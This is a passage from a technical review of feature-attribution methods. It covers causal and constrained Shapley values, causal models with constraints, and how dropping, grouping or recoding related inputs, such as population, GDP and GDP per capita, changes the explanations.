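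Sun and colleagues object that Shapley Flow's credits for all the features don't add up to the total. In this example, they sum to 0.3 − 0.2*k*, because GDP's outgoing arrow passes on credit that GDP's incoming arrows have already received. DAG-SHAP avoids this double counting because GDP is already 11 by the time the method reaches GDP's outgoing arrow, so that arrow adds nothing. DAG-SHAP's credits for the three features are 0, 0 and 0.3 under Model A, and 0, 0.3 and 0 under Model B. These match the asymmetric credits, though the two methods can differ for nonlinear programs.

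They also object that Shapley Flow ignores the part of a feature that its causes don't explain. The objection applies to the basic graph, but Wang and colleagues had added a separate noise source for every feature in their health data, and the arrow from that source carries the unexplained part.

Sun and colleagues use an example to show the advantage of arrows. Feature X₁ is random between 0 and 1, feature X₂ equals X₁ plus another such random amount, and the output is the larger of the two. For the inputs (1, 2), symmetric causal Shapley values give ¾ to X₁ and 1¼ to X₂, while DAG-SHAP gives them 1½ and ½. They consider the symmetric result misleading because X₁ also raises X₂. However, their calculation mixes two baselines. It counts the output as 0 when nothing has been set, but draws the hidden amounts at random afterwards. If the amounts were random from the start, the average output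 would begin at 1. When the same baseline is used throughout, DAG-SHAP credits the two features equally, with ½ each if the amounts are random and 1 each if they are zero. Symmetric causal values favour X₂ under either baseline, so the methods do differ, but the example doesn't show that X₁ deserves more credit than X₂.

In their experiments, DAG-SHAP came closest to a benchmark on all three datasets. The table gives the average errors when a neural network made the predictions.

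| Method | Synthetic data | Census income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Symmetric causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmark assumes the idea behind DAG-SHAP. The researchers split each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, calculated asymmetric causal values for the copies, and added them up. The test shows that DAG-SHAP gives the same results without the splitting, but someone who thinks credit should go to the columns a program reads would reject the benchmark. Wang and colleagues' test has a similar limitation. Shapley Flow had no error for direct or indirect effects on linear models, but they had defined the correct direct effect as the feature's coefficient times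 its change, which is what Shapley Flow assigns by construction to the arrow from the feature to the output.

### Explaining outcomes instead of predictions

Do-Shapley values replace the program's output with a real outcome Y, such as a patient's pain level:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, reduce the computation required by grouping coalitions that must have the same value. Once an intervention has set a feature, changes further upstream can't reach the outcome through it. For each coalition, their algorithm finds the smallest set with the same effect by removing features whose every path to the outcome runs through another member. It also finds the largest such set by adding every feature whose paths to the outcome all run through the coalition. Every coalition between these two sets belongs to the same group.

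Suppose Model B is correct and a country's outcome depends only on its GDP per capita. All four coalitions that contain *r* form one class, since setting *r* blocks every path from population and GDP. The empty coalition, {n}, {g} and {n, g} each form a separate class, for a total of five. RelShap also has five classes for the country, but it groups {n, g} with the other pairs because any two features fix the third. The graph contains arrows but no equations, so Witter and colleagues' algorithm calculates the value for {n, g} separately, although it equals the value for {r}. This takes a little extra time but doesn't change the credits.

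The running time is proportional to the number of classes, which lies between *d* and 2^d for *d* features. On 156 real datasets, Witter and colleagues found that the number of classes was often far below 2^d. They also built an estimator for cases with too many classes to evaluate. It is exact when it can evaluate every class, while the general-purpose estimators they tested still had errors with twice as many evaluations. They learned the causal graphs from the data and treated them as correct, so these results show how accurately the values were calculated but not whether the explanations are true.

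Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, reject the do-Shapley value function for some purposes. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes and the carbohydrates in breakfast both raise the glucose reading, but neither the reading nor breakfast causes diabetes. Do-Shapley values would therefore give both features zero, even though the glucose reading is useful for diagnosis. Conditional Shapley values treat a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because it is another possible explanation for high glucose.

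Their method observes the feature under study and intervenes on the others. The contribution of feature *j* to a coalition S is

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

Breakfast then gets zero credit, while glucose keeps its credit. A simulation of 3,000 random linear models compared a feature's association with the outcome before and after accounting for a second feature. When the second feature was mainly a common effect, observing it often changed the association considerably, but intervening on it did not. A second test predicted the protein PKA in the cell data from Sachs and colleagues. Another protein, PKC, has a slight positive association with PKA on its own. High levels of PKC got mixed or negative conditional credit, while the new method kept the positive sign. No independent measure of importance was available to show which sign was right.

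If the output of fₖ is used as Y under Model A, the credits are 0.25*k* for population, 0.023 for GDP and 0.3 − 0.15*k* for GDP per capita. GDP gets its conditional credit, and the other two get their causal ones. The three add up to 0.323 + 0.1*k* instead of 0.3, because the method observes a feature when calculating its own credit but sets it when calculating the credit of other features. The method works better as a measure of each feature's relevance than as a way to divide up a prediction.

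### Combinations that never occur

Analysts can always calculate causal Shapley values for a program's prediction, even if the values depend on *k*, because the program returns a number for any input. Real outcomes can be observed only for inputs that occur. Under Model A, do-Shapley values require the average outcome when an intervention sets *g* to 11 while *n* and *r* vary freely. Every country in the data has g = n + r, so no dataset can show whether an outcome responds to GDP or to the combination of population and GDP per capita.

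A standard check can miss this problem. Witter and colleagues prove that an analyst only has to check whether the graph and the data determine the effect of setting each feature alone, instead of checking every class of coalitions. This saves a lot of work when the concern is a hidden common cause. But the usual algorithm for the check uses only the graph and assumes that every combination of values can occur. Model A passes because it has no hidden common causes, even though the data can't determine the effect of setting GDP alone.

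Causes-first orders avoid impossible combinations in principle, but estimating the values can reintroduce them. The software for *Causal Shapley Values* fits a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the data. After *n*, *g* and *r* are revealed, the standard formula for filling in a fourth feature inverts their covariance matrix. That matrix has no inverse because of the identity, so the program must drop a column or use an approximation. To learn how each feature depends on its parents, Witter and colleagues use gradient boosting and Sun and colleagues use a neural network. If such a model deviates even slightly from the identity, the output of fₖ depends on *k* again.

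An analyst who knows the identity can prevent this error by writing g = n + r into the causal model instead of learning it. This is enough for the causes-first rule, but symmetric causal values still depend on *k* because some of the orders they average over override the equation.

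## Can an intervention respect a definition without treating it as a cause?

In models A and B, the GDP identity is a causal equation, so intervening on the derived feature deletes that equation and can produce an impossible input. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) avoids this by keeping definitions separate from causal equations, so that an intervention can override the causal equations but not the definitions.

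### Equations and constraints

A standard causal model lets a researcher set any group of variables to any values at once, so it can't guarantee that an identity holds. If total cholesterol consisted only of LDL and HDL, the researcher could still set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, although the parts add up to 190. A separate model for each description would prevent the contradiction but lose the relationship between the descriptions.

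A causal model with constraints has three parts. The signature lists the variables and the values each can take. The causal equations work as before, except that some variables have no equation. The last part is a set of allowed states, each giving a value to every variable. To find the result of an intervention, a researcher replaces the equations for the variables being set, then looks for solutions, which are allowed states that satisfy all the equations.

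Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with two researchers who study heatstroke, one using Celsius and the other Fahrenheit. In the combined model, one causal equation sets the temperature to 35°C, and in another, a patient gets heatstroke at 40°C or above. The constraint is F = 1.8C + 32. Fahrenheit has no causal equation, so the constraint alone fixes it at 95°F. Setting the Celsius variable to 40 correctly gives 104°F and heatstroke. But setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 leaves the model with no solution, because the causal equation still sets the temperature to 35°C, which the constraint does not allow alongside 104°F.

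In their logic, a claim about an intervention is true if it holds in every solution. When there are no solutions, every claim is vacuously true, just as "all my yachts are blue" is true of someone who owns no yachts. It is then true both that setting the temperature to 104°F causes heatstroke and that it doesn't. Software built on this logic would have to check that a solution exists before reporting a result.

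To get a useful answer, the researcher has to disconnect the Celsius variable from its equation, an operation that Beckers and colleagues write as disc(TC). The constraint then makes the Celsius variable 40, and the patient gets heatstroke. Setting a variable gives it a chosen value, while a disconnected variable can take any value that the constraints and the remaining equations allow. Beckers and colleagues prove that, for variables with finitely many values, a claim holds after disconnecting a variable exactly when it would hold after setting that variable to each of its possible values in turn.

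### Three ways to move a point

A point on a plane has Cartesian coordinates X and Y, and polar coordinates R (its distance from the origin) and θ (its angle from the horizontal axis). The constraints are R = √(X² + Y²) and θ = arctan(Y/X). In the model that Beckers and colleagues describe, all four coordinates also have causal equations that keep them at their previous values unless someone moves the point.

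Suppose the point is at (3, 4), so that R = 5 and θ is about 53°, and a researcher sets X to 4. At least two of Y, R and θ must be able to change, because holding any two of them fixed would fix the point's position. How the point moves depends on which two the researcher allows to change.

| Disconnected | Kept | Movement | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and θ | Y = 4 | Horizontally | (4, 4) |
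| Y and R | θ = 53° | Along the line from the origin | (4, 5.33) |
| Y and θ | R = 5 | Around the origin | (4, 3) |

The instruction "set X to 4" describes all of these movements equally well. Some movements also can't reach every value of X. For example, the point can reach X = 6 by sliding horizontally but not by rotating, because rotating keeps it 5 units from the origin.

### Doubling GDP

For the example country, let the constraint be g = n + r, and let causal equations keep population at 7 and GDP per capita at 4. GDP needs no causal equation because the constraint determines it. The table shows what happens to the prediction of fₖ when someone sets *g* to 11.3.

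| Disconnected | n | r | Prediction | Effect per unit of *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | No solution | – |
| GDP per capita | 7 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Population | 7.3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | Any pair that adds up to 11.3 | | Open | Open |

None of these results depends on *k*, because every solution satisfies the identity. Under Model A, the same intervention gave a prediction of 4 + 0.3*k*.

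Some claims hold even with both disconnected. For example, the model that estimates energy use as 0.9*g* returns 10.17 in every solution. The logic therefore lets us test for ambiguity by disconnecting everything that could give way and checking whether the prediction is the same in every solution.

Disconnecting GDP per capita differs from do(n = 7, g = 11.3) if population responds to GDP, although both determine GDP per capita through the identity. Suppose a growing economy attracts migrants, so that *n* rises by 0.6 for each unit of *g*. Setting *n* to 7 prevents this population growth. If only GDP per capita is disconnected, the growth still occurs, so *n* rises to 7.18, *r* rises to 4.12, and GDP's effect is 0.4. Standard causal models write the migration equation and the constraint in the same form, even though evidence could refute the equation, while the constraint follows from the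 definition of GDP per capita.

The analyst still has to decide which variables have causal equations. If population and GDP have equations that keep them at 7 and 11, doubling population lowers GDP per capita to 3.7. If population and GDP per capita have the equations instead, doubling population leaves the prediction at 4. Giving all three an equation, as in the example of the point, is more cautious, because no intervention then has a solution until the analyst specifies which other variable can change. The framework records the analyst's decision but gives no basis for making it.

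A constraint can have more than one solution, so an intervention on a category can be precise in one direction and ambiguous in the other. Berrie and colleagues discuss a smoker/non-smoker variable derived from the number of cigarettes a person smokes each day. Changing a smoker to a non-smoker can only mean zero cigarettes, but changing a non-smoker to a smoker could mean two a day or forty.

### Constraints that switch off

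*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) had already proposed a different kind of model, in which each constraint comes with a list of interventions under which it still holds. For example, supply equals demand if someone sets the supply or the demand of a product, but not if a government fixes its price. A definition, or a law such as the ideal gas law, holds under every intervention.

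They point out that a standard causal model has to include the gas law twice, once as an equation for pressure and once as an equation for temperature. Even then, setting both variables can violate the law. Their model has no solution when both are set to values that violate it.

For the country, g = n + r would always be active. If n = 7 and r = 4 also stay active when someone sets GDP to 11.3, the equations have no solution. The analyst can fix this by making r = 4 inactive whenever someone sets GDP, which gives GDP an effect of 1. To see what happens if population changes instead, she has to write a second model with different lists. Disconnection lets her compare both cases in one model, because she chooses which variable can change when she describes the intervention.

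Blom and colleagues' earlier work covers definitions as well as dynamic systems, although Beckers and colleagues say it focuses exclusively on the latter. Its main subject is dynamic systems, such as chemical reactions that settle into equilibrium, but one of its examples is a salad dressing whose model includes both the amounts of oil and vinegar and their shares of the total. Blom and colleagues' approach can also represent relationships that hold only under some interventions, like the one between supply and demand, more directly than a fixed set of allowed states can.

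### Drawing a definition

Epidemiologists have developed a simpler tool that marks definitions on an ordinary causal graph. *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data* (Arnold, Berrie and colleagues, 2020) draws double-lined arrows into any variable that others fully determine and gives that variable a double outline. It also draws a dashed box around a whole and its parts to show that they occur at the same time. Berrie and colleagues later added dashed arrows out of a derived variable, because it has no effect beyond those of the variables that determine it.

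In a graph of the country, double arrows might run from population and GDP to GDP per capita, with a dashed arrow from GDP per capita to an outcome such as life expectancy. The dashed arrow is less suitable when the outcome is a program's prediction. At *k* = 0, GDP per capita is the only input the program reads, so the whole effect passes through that arrow. The notation also requires someone to choose which of population, GDP and GDP per capita is the derived variable.

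An algorithm Ross Shachter published in 1988 passes a derived variable's arrows on to its parents and then deletes it. Berrie and colleagues object that this doesn't help a researcher whose question is about the derived variable, so they prefer to draw everything before choosing what to study.

The full graph also shows tautological associations, which are correlations that come from definitions. For example, GDP per capita and carbon dioxide emissions per capita both have a double arrow from population, their shared denominator. Pearson warned about correlations of this kind in 1897. Suppose that, unlike in the country data, the logarithms of GDP, emissions and population are all independent, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting log population, *n*, from the other two logarithms gives the log ratios a covariance of 0.3 and a variance of 0.8 each, so their correlation is 0.3/0.8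 = 0.375.

A model trained to predict emissions per capita from GDP per capita would use this correlation. For a country whose *r* is 0.3 above average, it would predict emissions per capita 0.11 above average, and both the marginal and the conditional Shapley value would attribute all of the 0.11 to GDP per capita. But total GDP and total emissions are unrelated in this example, so the attribution is no evidence that economic growth causes pollution.

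A shared denominator doesn't always have this effect. In the country data, GDP per capita is independent of population, so population couldn't create a correlation between GDP per capita and any other ratio. The tautological associations in those data are GDP's correlations with population and GDP per capita, which arise only because *g* is the sum of *n* and *r*.

### Adding or replacing

When parts add up to a whole, the effect of one part depends on whether the whole can change. Arnold and colleagues define the total effect of a part as the effect of increasing it while the other parts stay the same, so that the whole grows. The relative effect is the effect of increasing the part while the others shrink to keep the whole fixed. In terms of constraints, the total effect requires disconnecting the whole, and the relative effect requires disconnecting the other parts.

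One of their examples is the effect of an area's economically active population on its GDP. Admitting working immigrants increases both the active and the total population, so a government considering it would want to know the total effect. A job-training programme turns inactive residents into active ones, so its designers would want to know the relative effect. Only relative effects exist when the whole can't change, as with the 24 hours in a day.

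Analysts can switch from one effect to the other without noticing when they add the whole to a regression. *Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research* (Tomova, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this by simulating the diets of 1,000 people 100,000 times. Seven nutrients made up each person's energy intake, and each had its own effect on fasting blood glucose. An extra 100 kilocalories of sugar raised glucose by 5 mg/dL if the rest of the diet stayed the same. If the sugar replaced other nutrients in their usual proportions, glucose rose by only 2 mg/dL, because the replaced nutrients would have raised it by 3 mg/dL.

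The table gives the median estimates from several regressions, first when the nutrients varied independently and then when a common cause, such as a large appetite, affected all of them.

| Included besides sugar | Effect sought | True value | Estimate, no common cause | Estimate, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Total | 5 | 5.00 | 8.22 |
| Energy from everything else | Total | 5 | 5.00 | 5.49 |
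| Total energy | Relative | 2 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| Each other nutrient separately | Total | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Each other nutrient separately | Relative | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Tomova and colleagues argue that confusing the two effects may explain why nutritional studies get conflicting results, and that reviews that average the two effects can be meaningless. Their simulation uses invented effects, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the arithmetic applies to any study that adjusts for total energy.

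It also applies to feature attribution. Total energy is sugar plus everything else, so a regression on sugar and total energy makes the same predictions as one on sugar and remaining energy. If there is no common cause, the marginal Shapley value of sugar for someone who eats 100 kilocalories more sugar than average is about 5.00 in the regression with remaining energy and 1.94 in the one with total energy. Unlike the attributions for fₖ, both can describe possible changes, because each regression has only two inputs and a person can change either while keeping the other fixed. The choice of inputs determines whether the explanation is about adding sugar or swapping it for something else.

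### Composite variable bias

Even without a common cause, the regression that included total energy gave 1.94 instead of 2. Tomova and colleagues call this error composite variable bias. A regression on a total gives more weight to the parts that vary most. The true relative effect in their simulation instead weights each nutrient by its share of the diet. The error was much smaller than the spread of the estimates, 95% of which fell between 0.83 and 3.04.

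The error can be larger for other data. If independent parts with variances σⱼ² and effects βⱼ add up to a whole, a regression of the outcome on the whole has the slope

Σ βⱼσⱼ² / Σ σⱼ².

For the country, population has an effect of 0 on the prediction and a variance of 0.3, while GDP per capita has an effect of 1 and a variance of 0.2. Weighting the effects by these variances gives a slope of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the slope found by comparing countries with different GDPs. Equal weights would give 0.5.

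Whether 0.4 is biased depends on which way of changing GDP the analyst wants to estimate the effect of. It is the correct effect for a policy whose increase in GDP comes 60% from population and 40% from GDP per capita. For a policy that works entirely through one of them, 0.4 and 0.5 are both wrong.

### Is a ratio a summary or a standard?

Ratios make it harder to tell which effect an analysis estimates. Tomova and colleagues also replaced sugar with its percentage of total energy. The relative effect on this scale was 0.40 mg/dL per percentage point, but the regression gave 0.14, or 0.35 with total energy included. The percentage can rise because a person eats more sugar or less of everything else, and the coefficient mixes the two.

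Berrie and colleagues would choose what to study based on whether a ratio standardises one variable by another, as GDP per capita does, or summarises several variables. The original purpose of body mass index is unclear. Adolphe Quételet, who devised it, reported in 1832 only that weight increases roughly with the square of height. Ancel Keys and colleagues, who later gave the index its current name, wanted a good proxy for the thickness of a fold of skin. If the index standardises weight, a researcher should study weight among people of the same height. If it summarises body size, studying the index itself may be reasonable. The two analyses will probably give different answers, and a researcher can't tell which is right from the index's history or formula.

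Some composites create a problem that choosing a purpose can't solve. Doctors diagnose metabolic syndrome from waist size, blood fats, blood pressure and blood glucose, which may not change at the same time. A large waist can cause sleep apnoea, and sleep apnoea can raise blood glucose. Adjusting for sleep apnoea removes part of the effect of waist size, but not adjusting for it leaves the effect of glucose confounded. Berrie and colleagues conclude that nobody can estimate a single effect of the syndrome on heart disease in this situation.

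### When a known function helps

Knowing that one variable is a function of others can also make a causal effect easier to estimate. In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, Chen and Darwiche (2024) study cases where a researcher knows that a function exists but may not know the function itself. For example, a person's country determines the legal driving age, even if nobody has recorded the age.

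Suppose the driving age affects both how long people have been driving, X, and how many accidents they have, Y. An unrecorded common cause like this would normally prevent a researcher from estimating the effect of X on Y. But everyone in a given country faces the same driving age, so comparing people within countries holds it fixed. If there are no other common causes, the effect follows from

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(a) P(y | a, x),

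where the sum runs over the countries *a*. Chen and Darwiche derive this formula for a graph with a hidden variable that is a function of an observed one. Their general method removes such variables from the graph by drawing an arrow from each of their parents to each of their children, then applies the standard algorithms. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects*, a 2024 paper, combines this step with other kinds of background knowledge, such as independences that hold only for some values of a variable.

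The method lets an analyst remove an observed derived variable only if it is neither the supposed cause nor the outcome. Under Model A, she can therefore ignore GDP when she studies the effect of population, but the method doesn't help her estimate the effect of GDP. Setting a variable in this framework also deletes its equation, as in any standard model, so setting GDP can still break the identity.

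The standard algorithms assume that every combination of values can occur, which contradicts any exact identity among the observed variables. Chen and Darwiche address this by requiring researchers to list which combinations they assume are possible, so that the contradiction is visible before anyone relies on the result.

Identities among background variables can be harmless. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, give an example with two independent variables, C₂ and C₃, and their sum and difference. The sum affects who gets a treatment, and the difference affects the outcome. If C₂ and C₃ are Gaussian with equal variances, their sum and difference are independent, which can mislead software that infers graphs from data. But a researcher who adjusts for C₂ and C₃ still estimates the treatment effect correctly,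 because nobody is trying to change the sum or the difference.

### Attribution with constraints

Feature attribution can't keep identities in the background in this way, because it treats each feature in turn as the one that changes. Causal models with constraints seem well suited to the problem, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published an attribution method that uses them. Recent causal methods rely on standard models. *Causal SHAP* (2025) and Sun and colleagues' DAG-SHAP both represent the features with an ordinary causal graph. *Null importance* (2026), which compares several value functions for the Shapley value, defines the causal one with the usual do-operator.

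The closest method is RelShap, which allows only inputs that satisfy known rules but has no causal equations to disconnect. Lee and colleagues say that analysts can add its rules to any way of filling in hidden features, including a causal one. They don't work out the causal case, but it is easy to do for the country. With Model A, setting GDP to 11 leaves population and GDP per capita at their usual distributions, and applying the rule then removes every pair that doesn't add up to 11. This leaves the distribution among countries with that GDP, so the credits are the conditional ones, including 0.023 for GDP. With Model B, population keeps its usual distribution and GDP per capita adjusts, so GDP's credit is −0.017. Neither credit depends on *k*, but the choice of causal model still determines the sign.

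An attribution method with disconnection would let the analyst make this choice directly. Suppose population and GDP per capita have causal equations and GDP has none. When GDP is the only feature in the coalition, disconnecting GDP per capita keeps population at its average and gives GDP the same −0.017 as Model B. Disconnecting population instead gives GDP 0.05. If she disconnects both, the constraint allows any GDP per capita, and the method cannot compute an expected prediction until she supplies probabilities for the combinations of population and GDP per capita that produce that GDP.

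## Can the difficulty be avoided by dropping, grouping or redefining inputs?

An analyst who would rather not choose a causal model can instead drop a column, combine related columns into one, or specify a rule for how all the related features change together. Each option can prevent a method from using impossible inputs, but each has a drawback.

### Dropping a column

Deleting any one of *n*, *g* and *r* loses no information, and the other two can take any pair of values without breaking the identity. Two programs that agree on every possible country then agree on every input, so rewriting the program cannot change the attributions, and *k* disappears. But the attributions depend on which of the three columns is deleted.

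| Columns kept | Marginal credits | Conditional credits |
|---|---|---|
| *n* and *r* | *n*: 0, *r*: 0.3 | *n*: 0, *r*: 0.3 |
| *n* and *g* | *n*: 0.5, *g*: −0.2 | *n*: 0.19, *g*: 0.11 |
| *g* and *r* | *g*: 0, *r*: 0.3 | *g*: −0.04, *r*: 0.34 |

In the marginal column, population gets 0 when the other input is GDP per capita and 0.5 when it is GDP. With GDP fixed, a smaller population means a higher GDP per capita, so this country's small population gets a positive attribution. As with sugar and total energy, the choice of inputs determines what stays fixed when one of them changes.

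The two versions agree for *n* and *r* because these are independent in the data. That isn't a reason to prefer this pair, since other pairs are independent too. For example, GDP is independent of *r* − 0.4*g*, which is how far a country's GDP per capita is from the value expected from its GDP. With those two inputs, both versions give −0.08 to GDP and 0.38 to the other.

Dropping the wrong column can also make irrelevant features look important. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (Bhaduri, Ma and Janson, 2025) gives an example with gut microbes, measured as shares that add up to 1. The probability of a disease depends only on the first microbe's share. If an analyst drops any other microbe, a standard test correctly picks out the first. If she drops the first, the test treats all the rest as relevant, because together they determine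 the missing share. She can't know in advance whether she is dropping the one that matters. The same problem affects one-hot codes, where analysts usually drop one category as the reference level and their conclusions depend on which one they drop.

Keeping every column and restricting the coefficients doesn't help much. Suppose there are four microbes and the outcome equals the first one's share. Some regression methods require the coefficients to sum to zero, which changes them from 1, 0, 0, 0 to ¾, −¼, −¼, −¼, so all four microbes appear to matter.

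Bhaduri and colleagues instead look for a minimal set of features that makes the others useless for prediction, and they justify this by parsimony. For the country, this means choosing *r* alone over the pair *n* and *g*. This is a sensible way to describe a simple relationship, but it doesn't always give one answer. For example, a model's output of *n* + 2*r* can also be written as *g* + *r* or 2*g* − *n*, and all three formulas use two features.

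### Testing for redundancy

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) adapts the Shapley value to find redundant features. It measures how much adding each feature improves predictions across a dataset, for every order in which the features could be added, and takes the smallest improvement instead of the average. In one example, X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects the outcome, with noise added at each step. Once we know X₃, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome, but their Shapley values are still ⅓ and ⅚. MinShap gives both of them 0 and gives X₃ a score of 1.

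In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 observations, MinShap usually selected similar features from one dataset to the next. For a mostly linear model, the average overlap between its selections was 0.98, compared with 0.71 for a method that removes one feature at a time and measures the increase in error. But MinShap's shorter lists can lose useful information. With a random forest on California house prices, the three features it selected out of eight gave a mean squared error of 0.346, compared with 0.320 for the seven that the other method selected.

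None of the simulations contained an exact identity. With the country data, MinShap gives population, GDP and GDP per capita a score of 0 each, because each one adds nothing once the other two are included. An analyst could safely delete any one of them but not all three. The method can still fail after she deletes GDP per capita (*r*). Population still scores 0 because it doesn't help predict GDP per capita on its own, even though it is needed to calculate GDP per capita from GDP. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, which the country data violate.

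### A model that already uses all three columns

Deleting a column from the table doesn't change the model, which still takes three inputs. Retraining on the two remaining columns produces a new model, which may make different predictions. Decision trees, for instance, split on one column at a time, so without *r* they have to approximate *g* − *n* in many small steps.

Alternatively, the analyst can leave the program alone and calculate the missing input from the identity:

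h(n, g) = fₖ(n, g, g − n) = g − n.

The function *h* gives the original prediction for every real country, and its attributions don't depend on *k*. But she can no longer tell which columns the program reads. An engineer checking for typing errors would still need to test the original three inputs.

### Recoding a single column

Smaller changes to the inputs can also matter if they discard information, as sorting a feature into bands does. Replacing GDP per capita in dollars with its logarithm changes neither version of the Shapley value, provided that someone adjusts the program to match. Each number can be computed from the other, so every coalition keeps its value.

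Suppose a program reads *r*, and an analyst replaces each country's value with the midpoint of a band one unit wide. If one band runs from 3.2 to 4.2, the example country's value becomes 3.7 and GDP per capita gets no credit. If a band runs from 3.7 to 4.7, the value becomes 4.2 and the credit is 0.5. The average stays at 3.7, so the difference in credit comes entirely from where she put the boundaries.

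Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how grouping a feature's values affects its SHAP value in US census data on income. For one person, age had the largest SHAP value of any feature, 0.99. The researchers then divided ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its band, without changing the model. Age's SHAP value fell to 0.37, and it ranked fifth.

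They also retrained the model for each way of representing age, using data on 46,144 people in Virginia. Age's importance ranking shifted by as many as 20 places for some people, and where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. Merging white people with either Asian or Black people into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. The example with a fixed model is better evidence that the representation alone can change an explanation, because a model retrained with less detail about age may also use age less.

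The census data also contain an identity, because race is one-hot coded. Hwang and colleagues add the SHAP values of the race columns to get one value for race. This makes the explanation easier to read, but the underlying calculation can still create a person with two races or none.

### Treating related features as one

An analyst can avoid those combinations by treating population, GDP and GDP per capita as one group and always hiding or revealing them together. When the group is hidden, she has to take all three values from the same country. Revealing the group changes the prediction from 3.7 to 4, so the group gets 0.3 for every *k*, in both the marginal and conditional versions. If the model has other inputs, the group enters the Shapley calculation as a single player alongside them.

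Grouping exact duplicates loses almost no information. Adding a column for GDP in euros raised population's conditional credit from 0.063 to 0.095, and grouping the two GDP columns brings it back to 0.063. But population, GDP and GDP per capita contain two separate pieces of information, and a single credit of 0.3 for the group doesn't show how much each contributed. A minister who asks about GDP learns only that the three figures together raised the prediction.

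The Owen value is meant to provide that detail. It first divides the credit among groups and then divides each group's share among its members, using the Shapley value both times. For a single group containing *n*, *g* and *r*, the second step is the original Shapley calculation, so the marginal credits again depend on *k*.

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, find the groups automatically and don't divide their credit. With v measured from the average prediction, two sets of features A and B interact if

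v(A ∪ B) ≠ v(A) + v(B).

The algorithm combines sets when the difference exceeds a chosen threshold. It then scores each group by the change in prediction from revealing that group alone.

The result depends on which version of v the analyst uses. With the marginal version, the algorithm finds no interactions, because fₖ is a sum of separate terms, and it returns the same three credits that depend on *k*. With the conditional version, population and GDP interact, because calculating GDP per capita requires both.

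Even then, the search can miss the connection. It begins by comparing the first column with all the others at once. If population comes first, the test finds no interaction, because population alone gives no information about the prediction and adds none once GDP and GDP per capita are known. The algorithm then gives population a credit of 0 and the other two, as a group, a credit of 0.3. If GDP comes first and the threshold is low enough, it puts all three in one group. An analyst who knows the identity can avoid this problem by defining the group herself.

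Sivill and Flach tested their method on a simulated outcome with five features, one of which was an exact multiple of another. They then added a copy of a feature and retrained the model. The table shows the average error of each method's attributions.

| Method | Error without the copy | Error with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley Sets, conditional | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.073 | 0.150 |
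| Marginal Shapley value | 0.082 | 0.110 |

The stability of Shapley Sets is an advantage when a table contains duplicates. The errors are less informative, because the researchers treated the coefficients in their own formula as the correct answer. One feature was a multiple of another, so many other formulas with different coefficients would have produced the same data.

They acknowledge that the conditional groupings vary considerably with the threshold. If every feature interacts with every other, as in the model X₁X₂X₃, the method puts them all in one group and the explanation contains a single number.

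### Changing one part of a whole

Researchers who study mixtures have dealt with a related problem since the 1950s. The proportions of a recipe add up to 1, so nobody can increase one ingredient's share without reducing another's. Stat-Ease's *The Peculiar Math Behind Mixture Experiments*, a page from a statistics software company, uses three kinds of sugar with

sweetness = 1A + 2B + 3C.

The coefficient of A is positive, but increasing A's share lowers the sweetness if B and C shrink in proportion. The sweetness is 2 in an equal mixture and 1.75 when A makes up half the mixture and B and C a quarter each.

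For B, even the sign depends on which ingredient makes room. The table starts from an equal mixture and raises B's share by 0.1.

| What shrinks | Change in sweetness |
|---|---|
| Only A | +0.1 |
| Only C | −0.1 |
| A and C, in proportion | 0 |
| A and C, in proportion to what can be removed, if C must be at least 20% | +0.04 |

The third row follows Cox's direction, which keeps the ratios among the other ingredients constant. The last row follows Piepel's direction, which keeps the ratios among those ingredients' changeable amounts constant, according to Stat-Ease's *Trace Plot*. According to Minitab's *Cox's and Piepel's component directions through the design space*, the two directions are the same when the recipe has no constraints and the starting point is an equal mixture.

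*A Note Comparing Component-Slope, Scheffé, and Cox Parameterizations of the Linear Mixture* (Piepel, 2006) compares three ways of writing the same model. For the sugars, the coefficients could be 1, 2 and 3 (the sweetness of each sugar alone), −1, 0 and 1 (the differences from an equal mixture), or −1.5, 0 and 1.5 (the slopes along Cox's direction). All three lists are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which one she has could misread the sign of A's coefficient.

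Huang, Ailer and colleagues (2022) use this approach to adapt the partial dependence plot in *Supervised Learning and Model Analysis with Compositional Data*. Their method sets one part to a chosen value in every record and rescales the others so that the shares still total 1. They advise caution in reading the plot because the method may still produce compositions unlike any in the data.

In *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, Lundborg and Pfister (2023) develop a more general framework, in which the analyst specifies a path for all the parts at once. The effect is the average change in the expected outcome along that path. For example, the analyst can remove a microbe and rescale the rest, or gradually increase that microbe's share. In data on 561 gut species, the effects of removing a species closely matched those from a common regression method, but the effects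 of gradual increases agreed with it much less.

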